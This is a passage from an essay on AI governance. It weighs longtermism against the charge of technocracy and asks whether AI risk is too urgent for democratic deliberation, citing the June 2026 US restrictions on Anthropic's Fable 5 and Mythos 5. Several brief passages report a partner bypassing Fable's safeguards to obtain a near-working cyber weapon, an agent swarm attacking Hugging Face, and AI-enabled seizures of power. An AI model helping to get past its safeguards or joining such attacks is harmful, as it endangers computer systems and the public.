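A panel could treat the people who build AI as witnesses, which would let it use their knowledge without giving them control of the text. They would give evidence and answer questions, and members with no stake in the companies would write the conclusions. Former employees could be members if they had sold their shares. Because witnesses can leave things out, the panel would also need a way to obtain documents. The EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, but the UN panel has no such power.

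## Longtermism and the charge of technocracy

Many of the people who built the field of AI safety are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time or, in the strong form of the view, the overriding one. They reason that if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live are still to come, so preventing extinction could matter more than almost anything else. Critics say that a small group with unusual values has used its money and expertise to influence decisions about everyone's future. If the critics are right, longtermist experts have been choosing society's ends as well as the means, whereas Christiano holds that citizens should choose the ends.

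### How longtermism reached AI policy

In 2002 Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of an existential risk, roughly a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war.

Rich donors funded work on these ideas. The largest was Open Philanthropy, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), it had made $196 million of grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of them concerned existential risk. Elon Musk gave $10 million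 to the Future of Life Institute.

Some of the people these donors supported went on to advise governments and companies. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined the Washington think tank and OpenAI's board. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience passed advice from existential risk scholars to the government, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister.

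None of these organisations could make rules, and oil companies and trade unions also pay people to advise politicians. But advisers from different institutions, like members of a scientific panel, may be less independent of each other than they look if they share a funder.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at two of the field's main research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2024) later republished it as a book chapter. Their argument has five premises:

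1. The most influential approach to existential risk builds disputed values into its definition of the danger.
2. Most people do not share those values.
3. Scholars who take this approach are gaining influence over policy, with the support of a few very rich donors.
4. Fear of extinction can justify extreme measures, which may themselves cause a catastrophe.
5. Democratic judgement is fairer than the judgement of a small group, makes fewer mistakes and restrains extreme measures.

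They conclude that the field should recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and that its policy recommendations should go through deliberative assemblies and then win approval from a wider group of citizens.

Cremer and Kemp call the influential approach "techno-utopian" and identify three pillars: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that exploring forms of life beyond the human, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds, has value. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type. They write that not every publication that uses it supports every part, but the most widely read ones adopt much of it.

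Together, these views can have startling results. One of the lower estimates is that 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could live in the future if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

The values also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would include a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology, as well as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

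Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He proposed that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with it. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. For example, a transhumanist would think a permanent ban on superintelligence destroyed much of humanity's potential, while someone else might think it protected everything that matters.

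This objection is strong against the second half of the definition of existential risk, but it does not apply to extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree nearly everyone wants to avoid. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp's evidence for their second premise is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey sampled the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. It would still be surprising if most people accepted all three pillars.

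Public opinion on extinction seems to depend on what people are prompted to consider. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a survey that asked whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. Only 23% said yes without prompting. The share was 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when people were also asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

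Longtermists can take this as a sign that people come to agree with them on reflection. But the prompts directed attention to considerations that longtermists stress, and a prompt about the needs of people alive now might have moved opinion the other way. An assembly that heard both cases would be a better test, and Cremer and Kemp want roughly this kind of assembly.

### Exceptional measures

Governments often take emergency powers in response to a threat and then keep them. Cremer and Kemp call this the "Stomp Reflex". One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which expanded the American government's surveillance powers. Their best example is nuclear weapons, because these could destroy a civilisation. The United States responded to that danger by greatly increasing secrecy and letting the president alone order a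 nuclear attack.

These examples show that fear of a catastrophe can damage democracy, but longtermists did not cause any of them. Longtermism also had no evident part in the US government's order of June 2026 that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models. Officials worried about an imminent cyberattack can be just as hasty as people worried about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp worry that longtermism makes the problem worse, because almost any measure can seem justified if the stakes are astronomical. They don't accuse most longtermists of wanting to use the argument this way, but they fear that someone else will.

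### What the Vulnerable World Hypothesis says

On this point, critics most often cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people would, and a few would be enough. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

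- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a willingness to destroy civilisation.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

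Bostrom considers keeping dangerous knowledge secret, restricting materials and changing people's motives, and finds that each would work only against some black balls. General protection would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

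Cremer and Kemp inaccurately call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution". He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that such a system could protect despots and impose a majority's opinions on others, and that a world government might never allow alternatives to itself. He counts protection from "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, as one reason to build these policing and governance powers, but "offers no judgment about the overall balance". A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics frequently misread Bostrom on this.

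The article still gives critics reason for concern, because its summary for policymakers states that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill millions would need worldwide real-time surveillance, and does not mention the dangers of abuse. Bostrom also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. A minister who read only the summary might come away with much the same view that Cremer and Kemp attribute to Bostrom.

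Bostrom says the case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Someone would have to estimate that probability, and nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind. If a government used an expert's estimate to justify a surveillance system, citizens would lose privacy because of a number they could not check.

### How the paper was received

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. They published the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers improved the arguments. Others, including senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend the field's main funders.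 Cremer did not know whether those fears were justified.

Several funders replied that they were not. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to find money for critical work. Other grantmakers said they would not hold such criticism against anyone.

One commenter thought the real problem was the paper's quality, because it tried to cover too much and often asserted its claims instead of defending them. It dismissed the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, for instance, without setting out the case for that idea. The commenter also argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm, a view that others in the discussion found alarming.

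The funders may well have meant what they said, but even a fair-minded funder has to decide which criticism is good enough to pay for. This matters more when a field has two or three funders instead of 50, because a researcher they turn down has nowhere else to apply. The field became more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, could no longer give.

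### Gebru and Torres

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, people who want to build it quickly and people who want to build it safely share a utopian vision.

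The history does not show that a particular safety rule is wrong, and the label groups together people who disagree about whether anyone should build such systems at all. Their argument about engineering is better. They say that developers should build systems for specific tasks rather than systems that are supposed to do everything, which nobody can properly test because testing requires a defined purpose. A regulator could accept this without having any opinion about eugenics or the far future.

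### Can a minority speak for a neglected danger?

One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people can support preventing extinction without being techno-utopians. Ord argues that those who value what earlier generations handed down also have reason to protect it. One reader of *Democratising Risk* suggested imagining someone who rejects transhumanism, wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future lives at 1% of present ones. If people live for 80 years, that future contains about ten trillion lives, which at 1% count for as much as 100 billion present lives, or about 12 times the number of people now alive.

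This reply shows that the goal of avoiding extinction has wide appeal. Cremer and Kemp accept this but deny that other moral views support strong longtermism. People who agree on the goal can still disagree about how much to give up for it. For example, a parent might pay slightly more tax to prevent a pandemic but refuse to wear a freedom tag.

Critics of the paper also pointed out that majorities have often been badly wrong. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker, campaigned against slavery when most people around him accepted it. If people could promote only views that were already popular, no moral reform would begin. Minorities can also specialise in dangers that others overlook. In the 1990s a few astronomers warned about asteroids, and Congress told NASA to find most of the large ones that might come near Earth.

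These are good reasons to let longtermists research, donate and campaign, and *Democratising Risk* does not propose to stop them. But Lay had to persuade people, and the astronomers needed the support of Congress. The charge of technocracy is fair only where longtermists get a policy adopted without such a public decision. At least one organisation that grew out of the field, the Future of Life Institute, has moved towards the critics on this point. Its 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it.

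### Counting only the people alive today

Shulman and Thornley reply differently, arguing that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for decisions such as whether to require safer cars.

The analysis needs a price for reducing the risk of death. If people will pay an average of $1,300 each to cut their chance of dying by one in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a similar figure for 2023.

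Now suppose a programme would cut the chance that everyone in the United States dies in a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a population of 330 million:

330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 deaths avoided on average

330,000 × $13 million ≈ $4.3 trillion

A programme that cost $400 billion would be worth more than ten times its price, without counting a single future person.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They count catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying if one occurs is about five in nine. They value each life at only $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year, as if it arrived after ten years. This puts the benefit at $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life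 saved would belong to Americans who are already alive.

Shulman and Thornley's argument is a serious answer to the complaint about unrepresentative values, because it starts from what ordinary people will pay for their own safety. They also concede much of what the critics say about strong longtermism. A government that followed it, they write, might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. They want longtermists to commit to not pushing for it, in private or in public. The concession comes from an insider, since Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy.

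They do leave one role for longtermist ideas. Some projects, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. They argue that longtermists should try to persuade citizens to pay for these projects, and that governments should then spend what citizens are willing to give. At $5 a person, Americans would provide $1.65 billion a year.

### Who chooses the numbers?

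Cost-benefit analysis leaves open who decides, because someone has to supply the figures. Shulman and Thornley cannot measure the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. They defend the figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds like ours and to agree that their proposals would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

Estimates of extinction risk vary widely depending on whom a government asks. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 6%, or roughly 0.8% a decade, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%, or about 0.13% a decade. To cut the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, a programme would have to remove about an eighth of it if the experts were right, but more than three-quarters if the superforecasters were.

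The estimated benefit also depends on the other figures. It rises from $646 billion to about $8 trillion when Shulman and Thornley value a life at $11.8 million, discount the benefit by 3% a year and assume a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic. By choosing different figures, an official could make the programme look barely worthwhile or extremely good value without doing anything improper.

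The method may also extrapolate too far from people's preferences. Economists usually estimate the value of a life from people's choices about small risks, often around one in 10,000. A reduction of one in 1,000 is ten times as large, and at the same rate each person would have to pay $13,000, or $52,000 for a family of four. Many families don't have that much money, so Americans have not shown that they would pay the $4.3 trillion.

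None of this refutes the case for more spending. If each life is valued at $13 million, a $400 billion programme would break even if it reduced the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. But a spending total does not determine whether a government should spend the money on testing AI models, banning some of them or watching the people who use them. These choices place different burdens on different people, and Cremer and Kemp's demand that citizens have a say in them still applies.

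### People who cannot take part

As the commenter on Cremer and Kemp's paper noticed, their remedy has a gap because a citizens' assembly includes only living people. If the all-affected principle applies to future people, nearly everyone with a stake in preventing extinction is absent from every assembly and every election. Applying the principle here also gives an odd result, because the decision affects whether these people will exist, and if humanity dies out, there will be no one who could object to having had no say.

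Longtermists have the opposite problem. They speak for people who have never asked them to and can never dismiss them.

Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed ways to represent future people in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020):

- research bodies within government that study long-term trends;
- "posterity impact assessments", which would estimate how a proposed law would affect later generations;
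- "futures assemblies", citizens' assemblies with the task of considering future people's interests;
- a house of the legislature devoted to future generations.

The research bodies and assessments would only inform a decision, while a legislative house might be able to block one. The more power a body has, the more it matters where its authority comes from. Voters can elect and remove an ordinary representative, but future people can do neither. Someone alive today has to choose their representative, who must then guess what they would want. Two representatives could claim to speak for the same trillions of future people and still disagree about superintelligence. One might demand a ban because future people will exist only if humanity survives, while the other might oppose a ban because future people would want the cures and wealth that AI could bring.

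John has also proposed "retrospective accountability", which would reward today's decision-makers according to how people judge their results decades later. This would give them a reason to look beyond the next election. It would work better for slow problems such as public debt than for extinction, which would leave no one to judge the results.

Existing institutions that represent future generations have modest powers. Ministers appoint Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and did not fill it again after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Living people can always abolish such a body, which limits both the danger that it will dominate them and the protection it can give future people.

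In a 2010 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested the more modest aim of having present citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, so that future citizens can make their own decisions. A trustee would not need to know whether people in 2200 will want digital minds or small farms. Extinction would plainly violate the trust, and so would a permanent dictatorship, even one that began as a system to prevent extinction.

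Some later longtermist work has moved in this direction. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022), Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt argued that concern for the long term conflicts less with democracy than it seems to, and that democratic values may even support such concern. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group with longtermist roots, treated the overthrow of democracies as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. They reasoned that a leader with enough AI systems might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

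Thompson's idea narrows the disagreement between longtermists and their critics by giving them a shared reason to prevent both extinction and tyranny. It does not determine how much people should give up now to make either less likely. Future people cannot take part in that decision, unlike the living people who would make those sacrifices.

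## Whether AI is too urgent for democratic deliberation

People may agree that living citizens should decide how much to give up for safety, but doubt that there is time to ask them. A citizens' assembly takes months and a law can take years, while the leading AI companies release new models several times a year. If a disaster could happen before then, it may seem wiser to let a few officials or executives act now and consult the public afterwards.

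### Four premises, and who holds them

The argument for skipping deliberation needs four premises:

1. AI may cause serious harm by a certain time.
2. Democratic deliberation would take longer than that.
3. A small group could act sooner, and would act well.
4. Nobody could repair the damage from a late decision.

It is hard to find anyone who defends all four, but several people hold one or two of them.

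Two people gave timeframes for the first premise in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, briefed members of Congress in private the same month. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he thought they had perhaps a year left, and little longer than that.

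Predictions of when AI could cause a disaster are informed guesses. Experts have lately underestimated how fast AI improves, but that doesn't make anyone good at predicting when a disaster would happen. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would probably read scans better within five years, but five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists.

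Amodei addressed the second premise in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He complained that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He added that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage where he comes closest to the third premise. He says AI companies should work together on their own standards because passing laws takes time. But he wants them to do this alongside regulation, and he later warned, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

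Bostrom relied on the fourth premise in 2002, when he argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. Amodei cites a milder version, the Collingridge dilemma (named after the British scholar David Collingridge), in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Neither Amodei nor Hinton concludes that a small group should decide alone. Hinton was asking elected lawmakers to act, and Amodei wants slower development partly because it would leave more time for "public deliberations". People can also use urgency to argue for going faster. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". For someone who most fears losing a race to China, the same four premises support letting companies build without waiting for permission.

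### How long deliberation takes

| Process or estimate | Time |
|---|---|
| Time Anthropic had to obey the government's order of June 2026 | Under 90 minutes |
| Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots | One weekend |
| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | Three months |
| Doubling of the length of software task that AI can complete, 2019 to early 2025 (METR) | About seven months |
| Amodei's worry about a swarm taking over the internet | 6–12 months |
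| Hinton's estimate of the time Congress has left | About a year |
| Ireland's assembly, from its first session on abortion to the referendum | 18 months |
| Extra time that Amodei hopes a slowdown would buy | One to two years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | About 63 months |

The second premise is true of the EU's AI Act but not of deliberation in general. An assembly could meet, hear evidence and report within Hinton's year. The Act took so long partly because 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on it, and partly because of delays they chose. It became law after about 39 months. Most of the other 24 months were to give companies and regulators time to prepare. A legislature in a hurry could shorten that period without cutting any debate.

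AI changed enormously in the meantime. At METR's rate, the length of task it could complete would have doubled nine times in 63 months, roughly a 500-fold increase. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026. But a quicker law would have been worse, because the Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations and strengthened them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

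### An illustrative model of waiting

A simple model can show what the disagreement turns on. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government can make a rule today or deliberate for *D* months first. Deliberation lowers the chance of choosing a wrong rule by *q*. In each month of waiting there is a chance *h* of an irreversible harm that an immediate rule would have prevented. The chance that this harm happens before deliberation ends is:

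1 − (1 − h)^D, or about hD when hD is small

If the harm and a wrong rule would be equally bad, the government should deliberate when:

q > hD

If six months of deliberation lowers the chance of a wrong rule by 5 percentage points, whether to wait depends on the monthly chance of harm. At 0.2% a month, waiting adds a risk of about 1.2%, so deliberation is clearly worth it. At 2% a month, waiting adds a risk of about 11.4%, so the government should act at once. The two options break even at about 0.8% a month, or nearly 10% a year.

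The break-even point depends heavily on how the losses compare, and it falls to about 1% a year if the harm would be ten times as bad as a wrong rule. This is why people who take the risk of extinction seriously are so impatient. But a bad rule can be hard to undo too, for instance if it gives one company or one president lasting control of the technology.

*h* covers only the danger that acting today would remove, not the total danger from AI. Suppose the total danger is 2% a month but a hasty rule would prevent only a tenth of it, because officials misunderstood the threat or because the rule bound only one developer. Then *h* is 0.2%, which is low enough to make deliberating the better choice. Someone who wants to skip deliberation therefore has to show both that the danger is near and that a quick decision would work.

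### What a temporary halt changes

A government can also stop the dangerous activity for a fixed period and deliberate while it is stopped. Suppose a six-month halt removes nine-tenths of the harm that an immediate rule would prevent, and that each month of it costs society 0.3% as much as the harm would. The expected costs, as a percentage of the loss from the harm, are then:

| Option | Harm at 0.2% a month | Harm at 2% a month |
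|---|---|---|
| Make a rule today | 5% | 5% |
| Deliberate for six months | 1.2% | 12% |
| Halt for six months and deliberate | 1.9% | 3% |

If the danger is high, the halt is better than both alternatives, so urgency is no longer a reason to skip deliberation. But the halt does more harm than good if the danger is low.

Delaying or restricting AI can harm people. OpenAI objected that restricting a release keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, points out that delaying medical progress also kills people. And a halt in one country does little if a developer elsewhere soon offers the same capability.

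Setting an expiry date for a halt on advanced AI development affects who gains from stalling. If the halt lasts until Congress passes safety rules, people who want no advanced AI at all have a reason to block the rules. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes a proposal of roughly this kind by Senator Bernie Sanders. If the halt ends on a fixed date, developers gain from stalling instead. A fixed date still seems better, because it makes those who want to keep an emergency measure justify it again.

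### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government tested the third premise in June 2026, when it restricted two companies' models within two weeks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Gizmodo reported that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

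The legal basis was export control rules, which let the Commerce Department privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

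Lawyers doubted that the rules reached this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. A more basic problem was that people who use Fable receive its answers but never the model itself, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible, but pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law fell short.

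The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

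On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though there was no formal order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had reportedly raised concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, but said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default".

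Both episodes ended in private negotiation. Anthropic's executives talked to Lutnick and other officials (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

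Afterwards it was unclear who had been in charge. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. About a week later, a White House official said of OpenAI's model that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A voter who thought the government had been too harsh or too lenient would have struggled to know whom to blame.

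The episode confirms that a small group can act fast, but it does not show that such a group acts well. If Sacks was right, the order may have prevented serious attacks. If Anthropic was right, attackers could have used GPT-5.5 instead, so the order removed little danger and had nearly all the drawbacks of a halt. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could keep out the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Outsiders could not tell which account was correct, because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasons. Urgency might excuse this secrecy on the first night, but it is a poor excuse for the next 18 days, when there was time to hold a hearing and publish an explanation with the dangerous details removed.

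### Powers that outlast the emergency

People who distrust emergency powers worry more about how long the powers last than about their first use. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that its parliament extended six times. It ended two years later, after a new law had made several of the powers permanent. The United States declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

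The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that there is little evidence of a ratchet by which each crisis leaves government permanently stronger, and that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in emergencies because it is faster and better informed. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, which gives their argument some support. But Anthropic's promises about future models outlasted the controls, and the government obtained those promises without a vote or a public rule.

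Republics have long tried to act quickly in emergencies without making emergency powers permanent. In ancient Rome, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a crisis, usually on the Senate's advice, and the dictator served for at most six months. The dictator did not declare the emergency that gave him power. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department decided there was an emergency, chose the remedy and judged when the emergency was over.

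Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed a modern version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, a majority of the legislature would have to approve the emergency for two or three months, and each further extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 80%. Under this plan, Congress would have had to vote on the Anthropic order before it was lifted. A fifth of the legislature could eventually end an emergency that had become routine, but it could also end a measure that was still needed. That would matter if the danger from AI grew steadily instead of passing like a riot or a flood.

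### Who gains from a deadline

Warnings about AI often come from people with money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions readers who took the essay for a marketing ploy. A warning that a product could take over the internet also advertises the product's power. Amodei's plan would have the leading companies slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would benefit whichever company is ahead.

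A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to exaggerate. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gives much the same warning as Amodei, and companies that want to sell chips or catch up with the leaders have equally strong reasons to say there is no hurry. The same company can also have reasons both to stress danger and to play it down. Anthropic warned of catastrophe in general, but described the problem with Fable as narrow when the government objected to it. Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm about Fable, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies it with computing power.

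When someone claims that a decision about AI is too urgent for public deliberation, it is sensible to ask for evidence that others can check. An emergency order could require confirmation, within days if necessary, from a tester paid by neither the company nor its rivals. This would work for a flaw in a safeguard, because an expert can demonstrate it. It would not work for a forecast about next year, which is a better reason to start deliberating than to skip deliberation.

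### Deciding before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the American scholar Elaine Scarry argued that people wrongly treat thought and speed as opposites. Someone can start CPR within seconds because others worked out the steps and she practised them beforehand. Switzerland built enough fallout shelters for its whole population under laws it had debated in peacetime. In Scarry's view, leaders who claim that an emergency leaves no time to think are often asking citizens to give up a responsibility they could have met in advance.

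Stock exchanges already decide in advance how to respond to some emergencies. In the United States, if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. Regulators and exchanges agreed on the trigger, the length and the restart long before, so nobody debates the halt when it happens.

AI has no single number like a share index. Amodei also gives a reason to doubt that lawmakers can prepare for dangers they have not seen. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. In 2025 he therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose information. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for the government to have the power to block a release, with protection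 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days after he published that view, the government blocked Anthropic's models without such protection.

This difficulty applies more to technical requirements than to procedure. Even without predicting which flaw would turn up in Fable, a legislature could have specified who may suspend a model, on whose evidence, for how long, and when the company and other affected people must get a hearing. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. That ability is of limited value until the law also establishes who may order a company to use it.

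### Slowing down to make time

The time available for deliberation depends partly on how fast companies choose to build. If six months is too short, one answer is to slow development to allow more time, and Landemore and Tang would have an assembly consider how fast development should go. Amodei dismissed slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

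But the people with the power to slow AI may refuse to do so. Trump refused, and according to Alberto, China's leadership dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". American companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law, so Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

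These serious obstacles make slowing down politically difficult, but they don't show that companies are unable to do it. They also weaken the argument that AI is too urgent for democratic deliberation. If rivals would ignore an American slowdown, they would also ignore many emergency orders from Washington, so a small group acting quickly would prevent less harm than its supporters expect.

A slowdown is also a decision that someone has to make. If a few chief executives agreed on one privately, they would be deciding how long patients wait for new medicines and how long everyone else stays exposed to the models already in use. An elected government could authorise a short slowdown first and let the public deliberate about a longer one. Amodei wants an extra year or two chiefly for technical work on alignment, and mentions public deliberation as a further benefit. That would be enough time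 for several assemblies and perhaps a statute, but only if a government convened the assemblies at the start.

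## Dividing the decision between experts and the public

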